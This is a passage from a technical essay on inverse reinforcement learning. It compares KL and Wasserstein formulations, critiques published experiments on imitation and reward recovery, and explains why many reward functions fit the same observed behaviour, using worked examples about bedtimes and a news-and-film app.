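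The Wasserstein model moves each user separately. As before, moving a user is worthwhile until x is within λ/θ (a quarter of an hour) of the ideal. The 77.3 per cent of users who would have gone to bed after a quarter past ten now go at exactly that time (x = 0.75). The 10.6 per cent who would have gone before a quarter to ten wait until then (x = 1.25). The remaining 12.1 per cent stay where they were. The average bedtime is ten past ten, two minutes from the KL prediction, but the standard deviation is only 10 minutes.

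The KL model describes people who keep some variety in what they do, because it heavily penalises giving up a behaviour completely. It gives only the new distribution of behaviour, not who moved where. Unless the analyst gives each user a separate baseline, someone who used to go to bed at one in the morning is as likely as anyone else to be in bed by ten. The Wasserstein model describes people who care how far they depart from their own habits and who calculate the best compromise exactly, so each person's new bedtime depends on their old one.

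Real bedtimes vary, but the Wasserstein model predicts that every user goes to bed at exactly a quarter past ten. Even one user who goes to bed at half past ten has probability zero under this model, so fitting it to real data requires either letting users have different ideal bedtimes or using a method that tolerates small deviations from the prediction. The KL model avoids this problem because it gives every bedtime a positive probability.

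The difference also affects the inferred cost. Suppose the true value of θ/λ is 4, and an analyst has unlimited data and knows both the baseline and the ideal bedtime. If the users follow the KL model and the analyst fits the Wasserstein model by minimising the Wasserstein distance, the estimate is about 2.5. If the users follow the Wasserstein model and the analyst fits the KL model by maximum likelihood, the estimate is about 17. The second estimate is far too high because, under the KL model, a narrow range of bedtimes implies a strong preference, whereas these users have a moderate preference and no taste for variety.

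The models also differ when preferences are weak. With θ/λ = 0.25, the KL model predicts that the average bedtime shifts by 12 minutes, while the Wasserstein model predicts a shift only for people whose usual bedtime is more than four hours from the ideal, about one in 740.

| | KL divergence | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour absent from the baseline | Impossible, however low its cost | Possible, at a price that rises with distance |
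| Response to a weak cost | All the probabilities shift a little | Most trajectories stay where they are |
| Dependence on the ground metric | None | The metric sets the price of every change, and so affects the inferred cost |
| Computation | An explicit formula, but with a normalising constant that sums over all trajectories | A separate minimisation for each baseline trajectory, and usually a critic |
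| Data needed | With few parameters and a known normalising constant, error typically shrinks like 1/√N | With m numbers per trajectory, error in the distance can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/m) |

An analyst does not have to choose between these two kinds of person. Zhu and colleagues describe *entropic regularisation*, which adds a KL penalty to the transport plan so that a computer can find it faster. One version of that penalty also makes sense as a model of behaviour. Someone whose baseline trajectory is τ₀ then chooses τ with probability proportional to

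P(τ) exp( −[c(τ) + λ d(τ₀, τ)]/ε ).

This model becomes the Wasserstein model when ε is very small, and the KL formula, with ε in place of λ, when λ is zero. Between these cases, people care how far they move, but their behaviour still varies. The analyst has to know or assume a second weight to use the model.

### Does the KL divergence break down?

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for no longer using the KL divergence to fit the cost. Both concern the *support* of a distribution, meaning the set of trajectories to which it gives some probability.

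They first object that minimising the KL divergence between the log and Q_θ requires the log to cover the whole support of Q_θ, which they call too strong an assumption. The requirement runs the other way. Suppose the model gives films 60 per cent of evenings, news 30 and documentaries 10, and a log of twenty evenings contains twelve films, eight evenings of news and no documentaries. The divergence is

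0.6 log(0.6/0.6) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.3) = 0.115.

The documentaries missing from the log add nothing to the sum, because each term is weighted by its frequency in the log. The divergence is infinite only if the log contains something the model gives zero probability. If Wang and colleagues had the direction of the divergence right, maximum likelihood would fail whenever a model allowed more behaviours than a finite log contains, which is nearly always.

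The requirement is often easy to meet, because Q_θ gives some probability to everything the baseline does as long as costs are finite. For example, a Hawkes process with a background rate above zero gives a positive density to every sequence of openings, so every log has positive likelihood under a model built on it. An analyst who has a formula for the baseline can therefore usually rely on maximum likelihood.

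Maximising the likelihood can fail when the analyst has only samples from the baseline, which is the case Wang and colleagues want to handle. Suppose there are 500 simulated evenings, none with exactly the same opening times as a recorded one. The log-likelihood is the average of −c(τᵢ)/λ over the recorded evenings, minus log Z, which the analyst estimates from the simulated evenings. A flexible neural network can lower the cost of the recorded evenings by 10λ without changing the cost of the simulated ones. This adds 10 to the average log-likelihood, and lowering the cost further keeps raising it indefinitely, so the network memorises the recorded evenings. More simulated evenings would help, as would a limit on how steeply the cost can change, and neither requires a Wasserstein distance.

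The other objection is that adversarial training can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues cite work on GANs that found this happens when the real and generated distributions do not overlap and the discriminator relies on the KL divergence or the related *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to an equal mixture of both. If the distributions do not overlap, each is twice as dense as the mixture wherever it has any probability, so both KL divergences, and therefore their average, equal log 2. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then the same whether the predicted bedtime is wrong by a minute or by three hours. As Zhu and colleagues explain, the discriminator may then give almost no indication of which way to adjust the prediction.

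This is a good reason not to fit the cost with a standard GAN, at least early in training. It does not apply to maximising the likelihood directly, and it is unrelated to how much effort it takes a person to change a habit. Yet Wang and colleagues also use it to justify replacing the control cost.

### What the distance costs in data

The slow convergence of sample Wasserstein distances matters most when fitting a separate cost function for each user. Suppose a television viewer has 34 recorded trajectories, each described by ten numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the viewer's trajectories are spread evenly over all the possibilities and that the model is exactly right. If we compare the 34 recorded trajectories with 34 generated by the model, matching the two sets moves each recorded trajectory at least as far as the nearest generated one. That distance averages at least 0.6, and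 is larger in practice because most of a ten-dimensional cube lies near an edge, where there are fewer neighbours.

For comparison, a model that predicted the same central trajectory every time would be about 0.9 away. With this little data, the distance hardly distinguishes a model that reproduces the viewer's variety from one with no variety. The problem is milder for real trajectories because they are less evenly spread. Pooling viewers also reduces the error, but the distance then measures how well a cost fits viewers in general.

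Computing the distance exactly is also slow. According to Zhu and colleagues, the time for two samples of N points grows roughly like N³, so doubling the samples takes at least eight times as long. Using a critic avoids this calculation but adds further approximation. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) allows the critic to exceed the limit on its slope, with a penalty. When two scores differ by more than the distance between the points, the penalty is the excess squared, divided by 4ε. For two evenings a distance d apart, the best critic's scores differ by d + 2ε, and the estimated distance after the penalty is d + ε. With ε = 0.1, a true distance of 0.15 is estimated as 0.25.

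A critic that is too small or trained too briefly makes the estimate too low instead, because it misses the best scores. The critic changes as the cost changes, so this error can differ between candidate costs, and a lower estimate may come from either a better cost or a worse critic. An error that was the same for every candidate would not affect which one the analyst chooses.

### The 2018 experiments

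Wang and colleagues tested their methods on four logs. In three of them, the television log, Yelp reviews and Reddit discussions, the task was to predict which item a user would choose. The Yelp data contain about 35,000 reviews of 17,213 businesses by 100 people, selected for having written more than a hundred posts. The Reddit data cover 1,000 people who took part in 10,000 discussion events across 1,403 groups in January 2014.

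For each user, Wang and colleagues estimated a cost from 50 to 80 per cent of the trajectories, computed the best policy for that cost and ranked every item by the policy's score. The *top-1* success rate is the proportion of held-out events in which the user's actual choice ranked first, and the *top-5* rate is the proportion in which it ranked in the first five. On the fourth log, from Twitter, they predicted who would post by ranking all 280,000 users at each held-out event, ideally with the person who actually posted in first place.

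They compared W-IOC, the Wasserstein version, with KL-IOC, GAIL, behaviour cloning and two models of event timing. One timing model was a form of Hawkes process that treats each user-item pair independently. The other, Coevolve, lets the features of users and items change as they interact. W-IOC had the highest success rate on all four logs. On the three recommendation tasks, its success rate was on average 10 to 20 per cent higher than those of GAIL and KL-IOC.

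That figure could mean a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If KL-IOC ranked the right item first 40 per cent of the time, a relative gain of 10 to 20 per cent would raise the rate to between 44 and 48 per cent, while a gain of 10 to 20 percentage points would raise it to between 50 and 60 per cent. Even the smaller gain would be useful to a recommender system if it proved reliable.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the comparison shows the benefit of using the Wasserstein distance in both steps. It cannot show this, because W-IOC replaces KL-IOC's KL divergence in both steps at once. The gain could come entirely from the Wasserstein control cost, which allows user behaviour that the baseline does not, or entirely from the Wasserstein fitting loss. A missing experiment that would be easy to run is to keep the KL control cost, draw trajectories from Q_θ and use a critic to compare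 them with the log. Combining the Wasserstein control cost with the KL fitting loss would require some added noise, because the Wasserstein model gives most recorded trajectories a probability of zero.

People seldom review the same business many times, so a held-out Yelp review will often be of a business new to the reviewer. If the baseline came from each reviewer's own past, KL-IOC could never predict such a review, while W-IOC could. W-IOC would then predict better because of the baseline, and a KL model with a broader baseline might do as well.

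Two of the logs also have too few events per user for Wang and colleagues' stated aim of learning each user's "true cost function". Reddit users average ten events each, so with half the data used for training, the cost function of a person who could choose among 1,403 groups is estimated from about five choices. Twitter users average about two events, which leaves one for training. One tweet is not enough to infer how someone weighs their friends' posts against their own concerns. If the method predicts well on these logs, it must be learning something common to many users. That is a good way to build a recommender, but it doesn't recover an individual's cost function.

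The paper's only finding about what users want comes from this thinnest log. Wang and colleagues report that friends' behaviour influences when 90 per cent of the Twitter users post, and that the rest are more self-centred. They do not explain how they derived this figure from the estimated costs. Friends may also post at the same time because they are watching the same football match, and a model of influence could easily mistake this for one friend influencing the other.

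The comparison also omits simple baselines, such as recommending whatever is most popular or whatever the user chose last time. Many people watch the same serial every day, so the second rule might do well on television data. Without it, we cannot tell how much of any method's success depends on inferring the viewer's preferences.

Most importantly, the experiments test only prediction, not whether the method recovers a known cost. Wang and colleagues could have simulated users with a chosen cost and compared the method's estimate with it. The bedtime calculation suggests that each version would do well on users who follow its own model and badly on users who follow the other. A year later, Xiao and colleagues grouped the 2018 paper with others that replace the Jensen–Shannon divergence with a Wasserstein objective, and judged that such work had shown improved performance but still lacked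 a theoretical justification.

### Why a critic is not a preference

Most later work with the Wasserstein distance in this area uses it in a third way, as a reward for training a robot or program to imitate an expert. The reward comes from the distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. This differs from using the distance as a control cost, because the expert's own cost does not include it. It also differs from using the distance as a fitting loss, because the learner is trained on it directly, without a separate cost function. In imitation the critic serves as the reward, whereas in W-IOC it only helps to fit the cost function and the analyst can discard it afterwards.

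*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* describes WAIL, a method in which a critic gives high scores to the expert's state-action pairs and low scores to the learner's, and the learner changes its policy to earn higher scores. Xiao and colleagues tested it on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid robot walk, with about 50 state-action pairs in each demonstration. WAIL came close to the expert on every task with only one demonstration. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, GAIL needed more than 80. WAIL got worse on the humanoid task when it had more data, which Xiao and colleagues attributed to an inconsistent expert.

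They also claim that WAIL's critic is a valid reward function after training, whereas GAIL's discriminator becomes constant. A small example tests this claim. Let the expert be the woman with the app, who watches films on 60 per cent of evenings and reads the news on the rest, and let the two kinds of evening be one unit apart. For a critic f, the estimated distance is

(share of news in her log − share of news in the imitation) × (f(news) − f(film)).

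If the imitation watches films on 80 per cent of evenings, the best critic scores news one unit higher than films. If it watches films on 40 per cent, the best critic scores films one unit higher, even though her preferences are the same and only the imitator's mistake has changed. The size of the difference is also uninformative about her preferences, because the critic uses its full permitted slope even when the imitation is at 60.1 per cent. At exactly 60 per cent the first bracket is zero, so every critic gives a distance of zero, whichever activity it favours.

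This explains why WAIL's critic does not flatten out the way GAIL's discriminator does. Its slope comes from the rule that defines a critic, so it stays steep until the imitation is perfect, however strong or weak the expert's preferences are.

WAIL also rewards the policy for entropy, which complicates the argument. Training can settle at 60 per cent only if no change to the policy would increase its total reward, including any entropy term. Without that term, films and news would need the same reward, which is the constant reward that Xiao and colleagues criticise in GAIL. With an entropy term of weight λ, the reward for a film must be λ log 1.5 higher than the reward for news, as in the maximum-entropy formula with a uniform baseline. If training does settle, anything the critic shows about the woman's preferences therefore comes from the entropy term and the assumption that she would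 otherwise choose films and news equally often.

Xiao and colleagues could have checked their claim directly, because all nine tasks come with a known reward function, but they used these functions to measure how well the trained robots performed. For the learned reward, they show only a plot of its surface on the humanoid task, where it is much smoother than GAIL's. Smoothness makes a reward easier to learn from but doesn't show that it is correct.

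Adding a constant to every score leaves a critic's estimate of the distance unchanged. It also makes no difference to the learner if every episode has the same length. But if the robot can end an episode by falling over, the constant determines whether staying upright is worthwhile. In *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried six ways of turning a critic's score into a reward, on three simulated robots. The raw score worked well on one of them, HalfCheetah, and did no better than random actions on the other two, though the paper later reports two successes out of three. Three transformations that make every reward positive, such as taking the exponential, worked on all three robots. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a bonus for survival, which came from the transformation and not from what the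 critic had learned from the expert.

*Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* (Millard and Baheri, 2026) also uses the Wasserstein distance, and its result depends on the same kind of constant. Its method is meant to let several robots agree on a reward without sharing their data. Each robot estimates its own reward by the maximum-entropy method. A central server then adds a constant to make each reward positive, scales it to sum to one, and finds the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to all of them. The choice of constant affects the result because a large enough one makes any two scaled rewards almost identical.

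Millard and Baheri claim to prove that this gives a more faithful estimate than averaging the robots' parameters, but their theorem gives no reason to prefer the new method. It bounds the error by a multiple of the square root of the robots' average error. By the triangle inequality, a plain average of the rewards has an error no greater than the average error itself, which is a stronger guarantee when errors are small. The new method may still do better in practice when some robots have estimated their rewards badly.

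### Rewards from a transport plan

*Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) computes rewards from the transport plan itself, which avoids training a critic. The best plan is available only at the end of an episode, so PWIL uses a greedy one. Each time the learner acts, the algorithm matches its state-action pair to the nearest pair in the demonstration that still has capacity left, and the reward falls as the distance grows. Once a demonstration pair's capacity is used up, later actions must be matched to other pairs. The greedy plan can have a higher total cost than the best one (7 instead of 5 in a three-step illustration), but in the experiments the two were close.

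Dadashi and colleagues compared PWIL with DAC, an improved form of GAIL, on six simulated robots. PWIL's final performance was better on four, about the same on one and worse on Reacher. With PWIL, the humanoid learned to run from a single demonstration, of which only one step in twenty was kept, and its average score was above 7,000. Other researchers had counted the task as solved at 5,000, a score the robot can reach by standing.

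PWIL's results depended heavily on the ground metric. The method divides each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, so that quantities measured in large units do not dominate the distance. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, performance fell significantly on every robot except one. Wang and colleagues use the Euclidean distance. A poor metric in PWIL produces a visibly clumsy robot, but in W-IOC it may produce a wrong estimate of what people want, with nothing to reveal the mistake.

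Like WAIL's reward, PWIL's does not represent the person's preferences. If a demonstration contains one evening of film and one of news, an imitator that watches films on both evenings earns the full reward for the first and less for the second. The second reward is lower only because the algorithm has already matched the demonstrated film evening to the first film, whether or not the person tires of films.

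Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, asked how much of the success of such methods comes from optimal transport. They compared four ways of rewarding a state for being close to a demonstration:

- a full transport plan, which ignores the order of events;
- a transport plan that may match only states from roughly the same time;
- the distance to the nearest state anywhere in the demonstration;
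- the distance to the nearest state in the corresponding stretch of the demonstration.

In one set of tests, Dong and colleagues trained learning algorithms on a fixed collection of recorded behaviour from simulated walking and running robots. A rule that only looks up the nearest neighbour matched the transport plan. With the first algorithm, the average normalised scores over nine data sets were about 74 for the full plan, 77 for the timed plan, 75 for the nearest state and 79 for the nearest state in the right stretch. With a stronger algorithm, all four methods scored about 84, against 88 for the same algorithm with the true reward. The stronger algorithm was tuned separately for each method and only the best setting was reported, which may have hidden some differences.

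The result was different when the robot had to learn by exploring. On nine manipulation tasks, the nearest-state rule never succeeded. It can give a robot a good reward for staying near the start of the demonstration. On average, the full transport plan succeeded about 44 per cent of the time, the timed plan 50 per cent, and matching by stretch 46 per cent, or 49 per cent with some smoothing.

In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the full plan ignores the order of events and does nearly as well as the methods that respect it. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that respecting order is essential in this setting. Like those methods, and unlike the nearest-state rule, the full plan prevents the robot from repeatedly matching the same part of the demonstration. An experiment by Dadashi and colleagues also suggests that this restriction matters. Performance dropped significantly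 on three robots when the learner could match the same expert pair any number of times.

These experiments on robots may not carry over to people choosing programmes, but they suggest another explanation for the gains in the 2018 paper. W-IOC may have predicted well because it builds in some measure of which items are close together, while KL-IOC and GAIL do not. The television log came with 1,420 features of the programmes, including actors, directors and genres, so Wang and colleagues could have tested this by comparing W-IOC with a rule that recommends whatever most resembles a viewer's past choices. Such a rule contains no cost function, so if it had matched W-IOC, the success rates would have been no evidence that W-IOC had found one.

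## Why many different costs explain the same behaviour

Suppose the model of the person is exactly right and the log is endless, so the analyst knows the dynamics and how often the woman with the news and film app takes each action in each state. Her behaviour still fits many different costs. Some differ only in their units, but others lead to different predictions when the app changes.

### Perfectly optimal behaviour

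If the cost is the same in every state, all behaviour is optimal, which is the degeneracy that Ng and Russell noticed. Doubling every cost, or adding 5 to all of them, does not change the best policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat doubling and adding as changes of units, so they count the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 as the same. They prove that two rewards on states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment only if they are identical after both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

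The units of a cost function don't affect predictions about one person, but they matter when a company can spare only one of two users a tired morning, because it can't tell from their optimal behaviour which of them would mind more.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, causes more trouble because it moves costs from one moment to another. In the earlier example, a film costs the woman 1 in the evening and 6 the next morning, while the news costs 3 and 2. With γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 6.4 and 4.8. An analyst could instead assign the film a cost of 6.4 in the evening, the news a cost of 4.8, and every morning a cost of zero. The totals are the same, so she makes the same choice.

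In general, one picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the cost of each step from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except a term for the starting state, which the person can no longer change. In the example, Φ is 6 for a tired morning, 2 for a rested one and 0 for any evening.

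Now suppose she has a week off and can sleep in, so she is rested in the morning even after a film. With the original costs, the film comes to 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the news to 4.8, so she should watch the film. With the costs moved to the evening, the film still comes to 6.4, and she should read the news.

The second prediction goes wrong because the analyst attached the morning's cost to choosing a film. If the analyst had attached it to arriving at a tired morning, the cost would have fallen once the mornings improved. Ng, Harada and Russell stated their result for costs that depend on the state the person actually reaches, and in that form it holds under any dynamics. But every film in the old log led to a tired morning, so the analyst cannot tell from the log whether the cost belongs to choosing the film or to arriving at the tired morning.

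### Soft-optimal behaviour

Far fewer rewards fit the behaviour of a soft-optimal person, because how often they choose worse actions is also evidence about their reward. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out exactly which rewards still fit.

Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and let v(s) be the total discounted reward the person expects from state s onwards, including the reward for entropy. Set the weight on entropy to 1 and take a uniform baseline. The policy then satisfies

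log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s),

where E averages over the next state s′. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

We can get π and the dynamics from the log, but not v. Cao and colleagues prove that each function v gives exactly one reward for which the observed policy is soft-optimal, and that no other rewards fit. Any two of these rewards differ only by potential shaping, averaged over the next state.

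Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which is n too few. If a model of the television log uses the hour and the most recent of the 436 programmes as its state, it has 10,464 states and about 4.6 million rewards, and the log leaves 10,464 numbers undetermined. That is a small share of the total, but those numbers are needed to distinguish the appeal of an action from the appeal of the state it leads to.

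A small example shows the effect. Let A be the film page of the app and B the news page. On each page the woman can stay or switch to the other, and she does each half the time. With γ = 0.9, two of the rewards that fit are:

| | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 | −0.593 | 0.307 | −0.693 | −1.593 |

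The first reward describes someone indifferent to everything. The second describes someone who likes being on the film page and also enjoys leaving it. Switching from A earns her 0.9 more than staying, but it takes her to a page whose value is 1 lower. That loss comes one step later, so at γ = 0.9 it is discounted to 0.9. The two effects cancel, so she switches half the time.

Suppose a redesign permanently makes both actions in A lead back to A. Under the first reward, she should still choose each action half the time. Under the second, switching no longer has a drawback, so the odds of switching become exp(0.9) to one, and she should switch 71 per cent of the time. No amount of data from before the redesign can show which prediction is right.

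The KL version of the model in Wang and colleagues weights whole trajectories, so an analyst who knows P and λ can use the exponential formula to find each trajectory's total cost up to a constant. But the data may not determine how that total divides among the steps. If a film always leads to a tired morning, for example, the analyst can't tell how much of the total of 7 comes from the film and how much from the morning.

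### Predictions that need no true reward

Setting v = 0 makes the reward equal to log π(a|s), which an analyst can compute by cloning the behaviour and taking the logarithm of the resulting policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that this reward is useful beyond imitation, because it ranks policies correctly as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Changing v shifts the value of every policy from a given starting state by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies stays correct.

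The same holds if some actions disappear, because shaping still cancels for the actions that remain. If the service loses its thrillers and nothing else changes, the analyst can predict from the old log what a soft-optimal viewer will choose next. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) constructs estimates with valid confidence intervals for this case, among others. Turning off autoplay is different, because it changes where an action leads.

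### An unknown baseline

All this assumes that the analyst knows the baseline. With a baseline policy P(a|s) that need not be uniform, the formula becomes

r(s, a) = log( π(a|s) / P(a|s) ) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

If P equals the observed policy and v is zero, the reward is zero everywhere. The woman then has no preferences and just follows her habits, and this explanation fits any log perfectly.

Unfortunately, so does every other reward, once the analyst is free to choose P. Suppose she watches films on 60 per cent of evenings and λ is 1. If a film costs her 3 more than the news, the KL formula fits with a baseline of 97 per cent films. If it costs her 3 less, the formula fits with a baseline of 7 per cent. The same is possible for sequences of choices. Given any reward, set

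P(a|s) = π(a|s) exp( v(s) − r(s, a) − γE[v(s′)] ),

and choose v so that the probabilities in each state add up to one, which one can always do when γ is below 1. An analyst with no independent evidence about P therefore learns nothing about the cost from the log, even if the woman optimises exactly as the model assumes. The sign reversals in the earlier examples were mild cases of this.

A baseline P has the same effect on a person's behaviour as an extra reward of log P. Observing the person in more environments could therefore at best determine the sum r + log P, not r and P separately. The theorems that follow take the baseline as given, and most take it to be uniform.

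### Observing the same preferences in two environments

Suppose the analyst observes two soft-optimal policies that come from the same reward but under different dynamics or discount factors. Each policy gives its own formula for r, and the two must agree. This yields nk equations for 2n unknowns, the values of v in the two environments. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is then determined up to a constant if the environments differ enough. Their exact condition is that the equation

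w(s) − γ₁E₁[w(s′)] = u(s) − γ₂E₂[u(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the functions w and u is constant.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁ₐ and I − γ₂T₂ₐ side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T₁ₐ and T₂ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. They then stack these blocks on top of one another to form a single matrix. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank (the number of linearly independent rows) 2n − 1.

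For the two pages of the app, before and after the redesign, the rank is 3, as the test requires when n = 2. The redesign helps because once both actions in A lead to the same place, her choice between them depends only on their immediate rewards. If she switches 71 per cent of the time, the rewards differ by 0.9, so v(A) − v(B) is 1 and the second reward is the right one.

Passing the rank test may not be enough to identify the reward from limited data. Suppose the redesign is milder, and switching from A fails one time in ten. The rank is still 3, but under the second reward she would try to switch about 51.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under the first. An analyst would need roughly 6,000 recorded choices to tell the two rewards apart with reasonable confidence. Rolland and colleagues also warn that rank is very sensitive to small errors, so the test can give the wrong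 result when the transition probabilities are estimated. They derive a separate condition for that case.

When only the discount factor differs, the requirement is simpler. The transition matrix of each other action is subtracted from that of the first action, and the stacked differences must have rank n − 1. If actions have certain outcomes, we can check this by linking two states whenever the person can choose between them from some earlier state. The condition holds if a chain of links connects every state to every other. From page A she can go to A or B, so the two pages are linked. Observing a second person with the same rewards and no concern for the future would therefore show which rewards are right, because that person would switch from A either 50 or 71 per cent of the time, depending on the rewards.

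If the state includes the hour of the day, a person's choices cannot determine her reward. Every action at nine o'clock leads to some state at ten, so she never chooses between a state at ten and a state at eleven. Adding the same amount to the reward of every state at midnight therefore never affects her choices. This does no harm to predictions, but it means that we cannot tell from her choices whether she finds midnight worse than nine. Rolland and colleagues prove a more general result: if the state includes any variable that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather, the reward cannot be determined by observing any number of people or environments.

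Someone with only a log can use these results if the log spans a change, such as a redesign or the loss of some programmes, and the user's preferences and baseline stayed the same throughout. Comparing people with different discount factors is harder. A log of thousands of users surely includes both patient and impatient ones, but we can't tell from it which of them have the same tastes.

A company that runs the app can do better by deliberately changing it. Amin and Singh study an experimenter who chooses the environments and watches a perfectly optimal person act in each. An experimenter who can impose any dynamics can determine a reward on states, up to its units, with a small number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. A simple case suggests why so few are enough. If the woman's best evening has reward 1 and her worst has reward 0, the experimenter can offer her a choice between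 a documentary and a gamble that gives the best evening with probability 0.5 and the worst otherwise. If she picks the documentary, its reward is at least 0.5, and the next gamble can raise the probability of the best evening to 0.75. Ten such choices determine the documentary's reward to within a thousandth.

A company cannot impose arbitrary dynamics on its users. Amin and Singh show that when an experimenter can choose only from a limited set of environments, repeatedly picking the most informative one is close to the best strategy. Even then, a constant reward is consistent with all the observed behaviour, so the experimenter has to assume that the person prefers some outcomes to others.

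### Fixing some rewards in advance

Economists faced the same problem with their logit models. Rawat and Rust credit several works, including Magnac and Thesmar (2002), with showing that choices alone cannot determine a person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about the future. Economists usually assume the discount factor and the beliefs, along with the reward of one action in each state. The n assumed rewards supply the missing numbers, and the other rewards then follow from the choice probabilities.

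The action whose reward is assumed is often one that leaves things as they are or ends the process. In a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, described by Rawat and Rust, Lee and others set the reward for leaving the story to zero. For the woman with the app, the natural choice would be closing it, but closing it at midnight means going to bed, and closing it at nine may mean an empty evening. There is little reason to think the two are worth the same to her.

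An analyst cannot detect a wrong assumption from the fit. In the two-page example, suppose the second reward is the true one and the analyst assumes that staying has a reward of zero on both pages. The formula gives v = 6.93 for both pages and a reward of zero for switching. These rewards reproduce her past behaviour exactly, but after the redesign they predict 50 per cent instead of 71.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* relaxes the requirement. The analyst no longer needs to know the reward of any single action, only the average reward g(s) that some known policy μ would earn in each state. A policy whose average reward is known to be zero, which Rawat and Rust attribute to work by van der Laan and others, is a special case. To find the reward, one first solves

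Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is an action that μ would take in the next state. This is an ordinary linear equation for the long-run value of a policy, and standard software can solve it. The reward is then

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (average of Q(s, ·) under μ) + g(s).

The more general condition is useful because analysts can sometimes measure an average. If the app asked the woman on some evenings how satisfied she was, her average answer in each state could serve as g, with her own policy as μ, and the log would supply the differences between actions. But there is no fixed conversion between points on a seven-point scale and units of log-odds, so the analyst would have to estimate or assume one. An analyst with only the log can assume a value for g but cannot check it.

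*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of a recovered reward under new dynamics, which is where the ambiguity matters in practice. It shows that estimating the reward and solving the new problem together removes a source of error that remains when one does them in sequence, and confirms this on a simulator of sepsis treatment. Its guarantees concern the reward that the analyst's assumption singles out. In the two-page example with the wrong assumption, a better estimator would therefore bring the prediction closer to the incorrect figure of 50 per cent.

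### Restricting the form of the reward

An analyst who has only a log can still make assumptions about the form of the reward. One option is to assume that it depends only on the state, as in the costs that Wang and colleagues use. Rolland and colleagues point out that the linking condition for two discount factors is also the condition for determining such a reward from a single person. The two pages satisfy this condition. The second reward in the table depends on the action, so the assumption rules it out and leaves only the reward under which the woman is indifferent.

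This solves less than it seems to, because it depends on what counts as a state. If the state also records her last action, she can enjoy switching without violating the assumption. There are then four states, and the rank is 2, but the condition requires 3. From the film page she chooses between "A after staying" and "B after switching", and from the news page between "B after staying" and "A after switching". The two pairs have no state in common. The original assumption worked only because its definition of a state ruled out a liking for switching.

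Another option, which Rawat and Rust describe as common in economics, is to write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as a film's length or genre. If there are fewer weights than independent choice probabilities, the log may determine all the weights. Rolland and colleagues give a version of their rank test for this case, in which a shorter list of features makes the reward easier to determine. But a preference for anything missing from the list will be absorbed into the weights of the listed features. A flexible neural network, like the one in Wang and colleagues, avoids this problem but lacks the restriction that made the reward easier to determine.

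A deadline can also help if the reward stays the same until then. On the last step there is no future to consider, so choices reveal the immediate rewards. In the two-page example, if nothing matters after the last step, the woman switches from A 71 per cent of the time on that step under the second reward. Cao and colleagues prove that an unchanging reward is determined up to a constant if she can reach every state by the last step and if different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. They also assume the analyst knows what the final state is worth to her. For an evening with the app, that depends on how she feels the next morning, which is one of the things the analyst wants to find out.

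If a person's tastes can change over time, each time step adds its own ambiguity about the reward. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose the reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards for as long as one fixed reward can explain the policy, then begins a new interval. They prove that this minimises the number of changes. They also describe a method that looks for the smallest number of features, without specifying them in advance, by minimising the rank of a matrix.

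Both methods work from a log, but the analyst supplies the preference for simplicity. If the woman's tastes drift a little every evening, a reward with two abrupt changes might fit the log just as well and still be wrong. Preferring the simpler reward is sensible for producing a readable summary, but simplicity is weaker evidence of her true cost.

### Reporting every reward that fits

The analyst can also keep every reward that fits the behaviour instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) calls this set the *feasible reward set*. The paper scales rewards to be non-negative and add up to one, and it allows people to be imperfect. For each person, the analyst sets a limit on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best, and this limit becomes a linear constraint on the reward. The feasible set contains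 the rewards that satisfy everyone's constraints.

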